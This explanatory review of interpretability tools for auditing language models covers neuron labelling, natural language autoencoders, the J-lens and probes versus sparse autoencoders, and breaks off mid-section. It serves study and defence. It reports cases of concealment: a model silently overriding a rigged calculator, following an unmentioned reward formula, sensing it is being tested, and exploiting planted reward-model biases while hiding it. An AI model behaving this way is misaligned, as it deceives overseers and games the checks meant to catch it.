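The choice of test text matters for the same reason. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong reply to both Goodfire pieces, praises the work but points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tried. Results on ordinary text are weak evidence about those situations. The reply also notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques would work on the labs' private architectures.

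Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. They tested the descriptions in several ways:

- *Detection.* A language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
- *Simulation.* The researchers removed a neuron's activations and replaced them with values predicted from its description, token by token. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to recover. If removing a neuron did 100 units of damage and a perfect simulation could repair 80, a score of 73% would mean repairing about 58.
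- *Writing new text.* A model used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these tests. "Shipwrecks" and "the Titanic" would probably both separate a Titanic neuron's passages from random text, although an auditor might care about the difference. Simulation is harder because the description has to predict the strength of the activation at each token, and much of the variation remains unpredicted even for strong activations. The writing test is the most encouraging for audits because the descriptions worked on text unlike anything in the collection. But text written from a description cannot reveal related content that also activates the neuron if the description leaves it out.

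The sparsity result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed for each token still rose, because the total grew much faster than the share fell.

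| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

An auditor spending one second per neuron would need more than three days to look through the 286,000 neurons for a single token. Automatic labels make this quicker, but a person or another model still has to work out which labels matter.

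A fixed percentage also permits a smaller rise in loss for a better model. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one has a loss of 2, the permitted rise is 0.087 for the small model and 0.058 for the large one. This could explain part of the increase in the table, but it seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

Even the Qwen model that Goodfire tested looks less sparse when the count includes its shared expert, which is active on every token. Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Choosing the strongest neurons from the whole set lowered that share to 12%.

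Routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed very selective when inneratom-ai looked only at the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The group has not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

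None of this refutes the 90% estimate, despite the post's title. The test counts how many neurons a model needs, but a necessary neuron can have one clear meaning, and a rarely active one can have several. The replication does show that an auditor has more to read in larger models, even if every neuron is readable.

### One meaning or one role?

A neuron can be polysemantic, responding to unrelated inputs, and still have the same effect on the model's output each time. Shone and Dunlap found such a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. It adds "John" to the model's prediction both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention John.

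Each neuron can write only one direction, its column of the down-projection, into the residual stream. The neuron's activation sets how much of that direction it adds, and a negative activation reverses the direction, as happens with the "John" neuron. Shone and Dunlap therefore asked whether a neuron's contribution contains two unrelated concepts at once. This happened in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They used a readout called the J-lens to interpret what neurons write, so their count would miss any concept that the J-lens cannot show.

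This is a problem for the idea that networks pack features into neurons arbitrarily, since an arbitrary mixture should often write parts of unrelated concepts. It fits Linsefors's view that MLP neurons do not use superposition. An active neuron can still have more than one possible explanation. An auditor who sees the "John" neuron fire learns that the model is leaning towards "John", but has to look at other neurons to find out whether the subject is passwords or scripture.

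Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. An auditor could therefore interpret a neuron's output in much the same way across most layers. The effect of Hewitt's steering vector changed with its strength, which is a reason for some caution. Hewitt advises researchers to rely on strong tests of what an intervention does rather than assume that directions stand for concepts.

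Tigges and colleagues also define neurons by what they do. For each activation, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. They group similar patterns into "modes", each representing one role. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all their effect, and the rest had only a few. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

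For an audit, the tornado mode matters as much as the main one. If a model had a hidden behaviour that appeared only after a particular phrase, a neuron involved in it might have an ordinary main role and a rare mode that the phrase sets off. A summary of only the main role would be accurate nearly all the time but would leave out the rare mode, which the auditor needs to know about. Auditors should therefore ask for the full list of modes and how much text researchers searched to find them.

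### From labelled neurons to an explained model

Some researchers think Cammarata promises too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

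Potts made this criticism in October, before the papers by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap appeared. The experiments in those papers answer part of it, because a description that lets researchers predict and trigger a neuron's strong activations is more than a hunch. They still do not answer the complaint that the hard problems are as hard as before.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts the poles whose function a person can describe. Hilton's figure refers to how much of a model's workings anyone can explain, which has no agreed measure, so it is best read as an expression of how far the field has to go. People could describe most of a model's poles and still explain little of how it works. In the subject-verb test, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, then looked for the connections that mattered. They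 needed about 100,000 connections to reproduce just over 80% of the behaviour. Nobody can read that many connections one by one, even if every neuron is perfectly labelled, and choosing the right verb form is one of the simpler things a language model does.

Neurons are also only part of a transformer. RelP holds attention patterns fixed, so its circuits, like attribution graphs, do not show why a model attended to a particular phrase.

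Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes Cammarata's conclusion, IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had already described their team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly and measuring progress by results. By that standard, how many neurons have a single function matters less than whether reading neurons helps catch a misbehaving model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) begins to test whether it does, including in audits for hidden behaviours.

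The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms. The figures from inneratom-ai imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and so about 2.7 million poles. If 2–4% of the poles could not be explained, as Cammarata estimates for Qwen3-32B, an auditor would be missing explanations for 50,000 to 110,000 of them.

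## Can auditors translate activations into words without separating features first?

An auditor who works with neurons or latents needs to label each unit and explain how the units combine. Another approach is to train a language model to describe a whole activation in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested this on three of Anthropic's Claude models and used it in the pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions gave the auditors several leads that other methods confirmed. However, many details in the descriptions are false, and nothing in the training prevents this.

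### How a natural language autoencoder works

Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) rebuilds activations, but it encodes them as a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of latents. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

1. The researchers run the original model on a large body of text and save residual-stream activations from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. They rescale each activation to length 1.
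2. They insert an activation into the verbaliser's prompt, in the place where the vector for a token would normally go. The rest of the prompt asks for a description of it.
3. The verbaliser writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
4. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces h′, an estimate of the original activation h.
5. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared error ‖h − h′‖². It adjusts the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to smaller errors.

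At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because its earlier training never included activations in the prompt. The researchers therefore use a warm start. They give Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and ask it to summarise what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They then train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

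The researchers measure success by the share of variation explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − h′‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so an NLA that always guessed the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gives a score of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised the paper's NLAs to 0.6–0.8.

### Why the descriptions can be false

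The reward depends only on reconstruction. Suppose a model is reading a rhyme about a rabbit, and its activation is (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor maps "a rhyme about a rabbit" to (0.8, 0.6) and "a recipe for carrot soup" to (0.7, 0.7). The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.02, so the false description earns the higher reward. The reconstructor also learns from the verbaliser's descriptions, so both models could converge on the false one.

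In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether later versions had developed a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the wording, but it doesn't rule out one based on meaning, because if "carrot soup" stood for rabbits, it would still do so in French.

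*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more direct test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model. The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way. For a second, they asked Claude to fill the warm-start summaries with false statements, then applied the same reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the resulting descriptions claim by claim against 1,000 new passages.

| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
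|---|---|---|
| Variation explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variation explained after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true before it | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although nearly all of its claims were false. Reinforcement learning also improved the first NLA's reconstruction while making its claims less accurate. An auditor therefore can't treat a good reconstruction score as evidence that the descriptions are true.

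One likely reason is that reconstruction depends mostly on the end of the description, which usually quotes the last token the model read. Claude tended to quote that token correctly even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary still reached 0.67.

Reinforcement learning did remove useless text. When Claude ended every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Because the sentence was always the same, it gave the reconstructor no information. A false claim that varies with the input can be informative, so training is less likely to remove it.

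The Qwen NLAs were small and used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard setup. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was more accurate, although it explained only 61% of the variation. According to the same post, 64% of its claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about specific details.

### How informative are they?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions contained information that the activations should hold, such as a user's occupation when the conversation made it clear. Across five such tests, scores rose during training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test, where most of its accuracy came from the warm start. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are useful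 for comparing versions of an NLA but can't show that it finds anything new.

The false claims are usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description correctly identified the topic but named a source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

The researchers suggest two ways to judge whether a claim in a description is true. They compared descriptions from the last ten tokens of a passage and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify any single claim.

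An auditor doesn't need these methods to check claims about the text, since reading it is enough. The methods would be more useful for claims about what the model was computing, but the researchers could test them only on claims about the text. Repetition may be less reliable for claims about computation, because the verbaliser could also make the same mistake from one token to the next.

### Leads from the Opus 4.6 audit

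In practice, the researchers read the descriptions for repeated themes and then look for independent evidence.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before it began to reply. The prompt mentioned vodka, but references to Russian appeared before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each involving a different language, the descriptions consistently mentioned the language the model later used and almost never any other foreign language.

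This suggested that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They got this idea from the NLA's output, then searched the data for evidence and found examples of such pairs.

In a second case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem using a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

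An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. Latents for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and the model relied more on this early answer than on the tool's result. The graph is much weaker evidence about whether the model was being deceptive, which an auditor would care about most.

Researchers can also check a description by editing it. They pass the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and use the difference between the two activations as a steering vector. In a test on Opus 4.6, the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered with the difference, which produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector. This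 is evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Detecting a model's suspicion that it is being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test, because the model may behave differently in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as test-aware if the description of any token's activation referred to a test. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of awareness in 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, though the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

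Counting a response as aware if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test makes false alarms more likely. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, about 5% of responses would count as aware. False alarms alone can't explain the difference between benchmarks and ordinary conversations, since the researchers used the same method for both. However, the verbaliser is a copy of Claude, so it might recognise a benchmark from information in the activation even if the original model had not recognised it.

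The researchers therefore kept the prompts the same and steered the model's internal state towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. In all six evaluations, measured awareness rose or fell as expected, including in some where the model never mentioned being tested. In a separate check on 11 evaluations, more realistic prompts lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged.

These results support using the measure to compare tests, but not to estimate how often the model suspects it is being tested. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the measure detected less awareness than the model openly expressed. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the random samples mostly missed the relevant passages. Even descriptions taken right next to a passage where the model openly said it suspected a test did not mention that suspicion.

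Reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require about five million tokens of description, and the researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. They also found that training takes a lot of computation. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

### The automated audit

The researchers also gave NLAs to an AI auditor investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted behaviour. The model had read documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal what it was doing. The auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these errors. (The wider evidence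 from such auditing games needs separate treatment.)

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and in fewer than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The SAE found latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for reward-model bias itself. The NLA's descriptions sometimes labelled a habit as a known reward-model bias, and a few named the Oxford study.

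With a success rate of 12–15%, most audits failed. If runs were independent, ten attempts would have a 72–80% chance of at least one success, but the auditor would need a way to tell which report was right. The NLA didn't help the auditor find many more of the individual habits. It also gave no benefit when the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, because a simple search for "reward model" found the fictional study almost immediately.

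The researchers also had an advantage that an outside auditor would lack, because they trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer produced text about specific biases but not about reward models. The SAE used the same layer as the main NLA, so the comparison between the tools is still informative, but the success rate may be lower on a model that nobody has studied.

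### Asking questions about an activation

An auditor with a particular concern might prefer to ask about it directly, using an activation oracle. This is a language model that answers questions about an activation, such as whether the model that produced it is aware of being tested. Researchers train these oracles on activations from conversations where an earlier instruction establishes the correct answer.

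Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned several versions of the Opus 4.6 verbaliser into oracles. These did better than an oracle with no earlier training in reading activations. But first training the model to reproduce the text just before an activation often worked about as well and took less compute.

With oracles, the question itself can suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the model inferred that a user was Russian might give a plausible guess without using the activation, so an unprompted description that mentions Russian is stronger evidence. Small changes in wording also shifted the oracles' scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. One oracle received an activation from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks and invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The oracles were trained on a single, narrow set of questions, so better training might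 reduce these errors.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an activation would make the model more likely to say, immediately or later. It produces a ranked list of words instead of sentences and does not need a second language model. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. In this case, it records how much each number in the final layer's residual stream would change if each number in an earlier layer changed slightly. For each layer, the researchers calculate

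J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

over tokens t, the same and later tokens t′, and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J, rescale the result and multiply that by the matrix that the model normally uses to score possible next tokens. The tokens with the highest scores form the list.

An activation's effect on one prompt depends partly on what the model is doing there, so averaging is used to keep the effects that hold across many contexts. The average can therefore reveal words that the model is not about to say. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while calculating 3² − 2 without writing it out, the list included "nine" in one group of layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output.

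The researchers also tested whether these directions affect the model's output. They asked it to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. When they replaced the "soccer" direction with the one for "rugby", it answered "rugby".

The lens's readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers, and each entry on its list is a single token, although many concepts need several. Sparse combinations of its word directions account for at most 10% of the variation in activations. A model can also use information that never appears on the list. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared only when the model was asked about time. An auditor who finds no trace of a concept on the list therefore can't conclude that the model isn't using it.

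The average can also be noisy. Suppose strengthening an activation raises the score for "rugby" by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 at three tokens but lowers it by 17 at a fourth. The average effect is −3.5, even though the score rose at three of the four tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address this with the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard groups that give poor readings. It also calculates the sensitivities differently and filters out spurious words. In their preliminary tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

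Outside results are mixed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the J-lens with the older logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step directly to earlier layers. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are much smaller and older than Claude and may do less of the unspoken reasoning that the lens is meant to reveal. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the method a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens. It also points out that the method shows which variables a model represents but little about how the model computes them.

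### Does polysemanticity still matter?

Auditors who translate activations into words don't need to find units with one meaning each. An NLA can describe an activation even if every neuron behind it is polysemantic, and it may be able to use information that a linear probe or an SAE would miss.

But a translator can't recover a distinction that the activation doesn't contain. In the pentagon network, features 1 and 3 together produce the same activation as feature 2 at a strength of 0.62. A verbaliser would receive the same input in both cases, so its output couldn't depend on which features were active. Rescaling every activation to length 1 adds to the ambiguity, because the combination of features 1 and 3 then also matches feature 2 at full strength.

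The J-lens doesn't fully avoid the separation problem either. It has more word directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions overlap and many combinations of them produce the same activation. To list the active concepts, the researchers look for a combination of a small number of words, usually no more than 25. This is dictionary learning with a dictionary of named directions fixed in advance, and an auditor still has to decide which combination is correct.

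Checking a translation is also harder than checking a label. An auditor can test a latent's label against the passages that activate it, but an NLA produces a new description for each activation, so there is no fixed label to test. In the calculator case, the researchers checked the description with an attribution graph made of latents, which can themselves be impure. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" and finding the faulty training data avoided that problem, but an outside auditor may not have access to the training data.

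Some information may not be expressible in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe it, even if other methods could detect it in the activations. They did not find this an obstacle in their audits, but an auditor might never notice such a failure.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that this was no longer the team's main focus. The team now gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction. Nanda and colleagues described a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

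One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites a similar concern about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Another is that investigators need to examine actual misconduct, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. They want to know what the model was considering when it acted and what influenced its decision.

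These reasons concern what safety teams need now and do not show that full decomposition is impossible. A partial reading may explain one incident, particularly if investigators can check it against logs or training data. It would not give them the complete set of features that Olah hoped might support claims about everything a model could do.

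## How well do these tools detect something the auditor already has in mind?

Polysemanticity matters least when the auditor already knows what to look for. If the auditor can name a property and collect examples with and without it, a simple classifier called a linear probe can often detect that property from the model's activations, even when every unit is polysemantic. Probes have done this better than sparse autoencoders in most controlled comparisons. The main weaknesses of probes come from their training examples.

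### How a linear probe works

To build a probe, the auditor labels a set of texts by hand, runs the model on them and saves the activation h from one layer. The probe then calculates

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The list w holds one weight for each number in the activation h, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function converts the weighted sum w·h plus b into a probability p. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for examples with the property and low for the rest.

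The weights define a direction in activation space, and no single unit has to have a meaning of its own. In the made-up layer with a river neuron and a loan neuron, rivers add (1, 1) times their strength to the output, and loans add (1, −1) times theirs. A passage with rivers at strength 2 and loans at strength 3 gives (5, −1). Both numbers depend on both topics, but the weights (0.5, 0.5) cancel the loans and give 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, the strength of rivers.

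In a layer with more features than dimensions, the cancellation leaves some interference. But a probe only has to avoid the features that would cause errors on one question, whereas an SAE has to learn a dictionary for everything in the layer.

A probe can also detect properties that have no latent of their own. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted the size of the error in estimating a particle's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE latent passed the researchers' checks for that property. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random example with the property higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

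### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. A probe can use any pattern that separates its training examples, including accidental ones. The team reasoned that a classifier limited to a few meaningful SAE latents would learn fewer accidental patterns. In 2025 they reported a test of this idea, using classifiers to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version.

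The training set had 4,046 examples. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, additions meant to get past a model's safeguards. Other harmful-sounding texts came with instructions that made them innocent, such as a request to count the words. A second set of 3,850 examples used different sources, jailbreaks and innocent instructions.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the second set. Single latents generally did much worse. Combinations of about 20 latents worked well on familiar data but did clearly worse than the probe on the second set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

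The SAEs had also lost relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations, the AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the second set. An auditor who checked only familiar data would barely have noticed the loss. The team could not tell whether the SAEs had missed a concept that the model represents, or whether "harmful intent" is a blend of many concepts that no good dictionary would store as a single feature.

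The SAEs had helped to clean the data behind this result, because a latent for question marks revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without that correction, the linear probe would probably have learned to rely on that accidental difference and done worse. Harmful intent is also visible in the text of a request, so we can infer little from the result about whether a probe can detect an intention that the model itself is hiding.

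### The same comparison on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison, with tasks ranging from recognising basketball players' names to judging grammar. For each task, they selected the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 latents, and trained a classifier on them.

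With enough SAEs to choose from, one will beat the alternatives on the test data by luck. To prevent this, the researchers simulated two analysts who each pick the method that does best on separate validation data and only then measure it on the test data. One analyst could choose from five standard classifiers, and the other could also choose SAE probes.

With plenty of balanced data, the second analyst chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse overall. Having SAE probes as an option did not help on average when training examples were scarce or when one class was rare. In a direct comparison, SAE probes did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data.

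A latent's name can sound plausible and still mislead an auditor about what the latent detects. One latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected that phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest activation anywhere in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. However, the competing probes still read only the last token. Once they could learn which tokens to weight most heavily, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. The researchers write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared after they looked for a stronger baseline. A 2026 survey,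 *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, cautions that studies differ in several other ways, so the choice of tokens can't explain every positive result.

SAEs did have an advantage on a grammar dataset with many wrong labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those disputed examples, a single latent for ungrammatical text was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression probe, probably because the probe had learned some of the labeling mistakes and the latent had formed without the labels.

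Newer SAEs have not changed the overall result much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a design that beat earlier ones on SAEBench but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets. Linear probes also beat SAEs on artificial data, where researchers know exactly which features are present. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the probes averaged 0.974 on F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Those probes covered only the 4,096 most common features and were trained on two million activations, so the test is weak evidence about rare ones.

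### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. The researchers took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models from existing descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 passages that contained it, and the researchers paired these with 72 ordinary responses. The detection test also included deliberately misleading passages, such as ones that used a related word in a different sense.

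The steering test involved changing the model's activations while it answered instructions unrelated to the concept. Another language model rated each answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three ratings is low.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two classes' average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
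| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |

Most of the SAE's poor detection result came from choosing latents by their descriptions, as the two SAE rows show. Choosing them with labelled examples instead closed about nine tenths of the gap to the linear probe, so in most cases the dictionary contained a usable latent but the description pointed to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss broader ideas. A method using only word counts scored 0.914, which suggests that the detection test was fairly easy despite its traps.

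The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer. The river example suggests why. If every training passage is about either rivers or loans, the best separating direction is (0, 1). Adding that direction to an activation adds half a unit of rivers but also removes half a unit of loans. A probe can therefore be right even if its direction steers badly.

### Two replies in defence of SAEs

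In *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) blame the weak steering scores on the descriptions of the latents. They replaced the descriptions with tags that users had attached to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. They matched a latent to a tag if the latent was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. For each forum, they kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each latent separately.

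On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but usually less well than prompting. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers left out the step that selects latents for their effect on the output. A latent's name can therefore be a good guide to what it does, as long as the name comes from labelled data.

This does correct AxBench, but only narrowly. Keeping the 50 best matches shows that some latents steer well, but not that a concept chosen by an auditor will have such a latent. The method also needs labelled examples, and an auditor who has those could train a probe instead.

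Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept the negative results but argue that they apply only to concepts researchers know in advance. When researchers want to discover concepts, for example to learn what makes people click on a headline, they can't use labelled examples because they don't yet know what to label. Peng and colleagues also say that SAEs do worse when the concept is known because an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information about the input than the activation it came from, and in practice contains less.

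### SAE features as readable detectors

An auditor may prefer a less accurate detector if people can see what it relies on. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compared two probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The probe on SAE latents was less accurate than the one on raw activations, but its large weights fell on a few latents, which a person could look up. The other probe spread small weights over thousands of numbers.

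Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) took this further in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They built a detector of AI-written text, a tool that schools and journals might use to accuse someone of using AI. They automatically generated descriptions of the latents in Gemma 2 2B SAEs and tested how well each description predicted its latent's activity in 50 documents. They kept only the latents whose predicted and actual activity had a correlation of at least 0.7, and trained a simple classifier on those. For any decision, a user can see which latents contributed most and read their descriptions.

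| Detector | AUROC on familiar text | AUROC on an unfamiliar test set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B retrained as a detector | 0.998 | 0.856 |
| Classifier on grammar and style counts | 0.819 | 0.777 |
| Classifier on well-described SAE latents | 0.969 | 0.953 |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the SAE classifier caught 89% of the AI-written documents in the unfamiliar set, and the retrained model caught 53%. This seems to contradict the harmful-intent result, where SAEs did worse on unfamiliar data, but the two tests compared SAEs with different methods. Retraining a whole model can fit it closely to its training data, and the main comparison here did not include a linear probe on the original model's activations. Dugan and colleagues present readability as the main benefit of such classifiers.

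They also built a version that explains the retrained detector by applying SAEs to its activations. It scored only 0.824 on the unfamiliar set, slightly below the detector itself. Making a flawed detector readable doesn't remove its flaws, but it gives an auditor a better chance of seeing them.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

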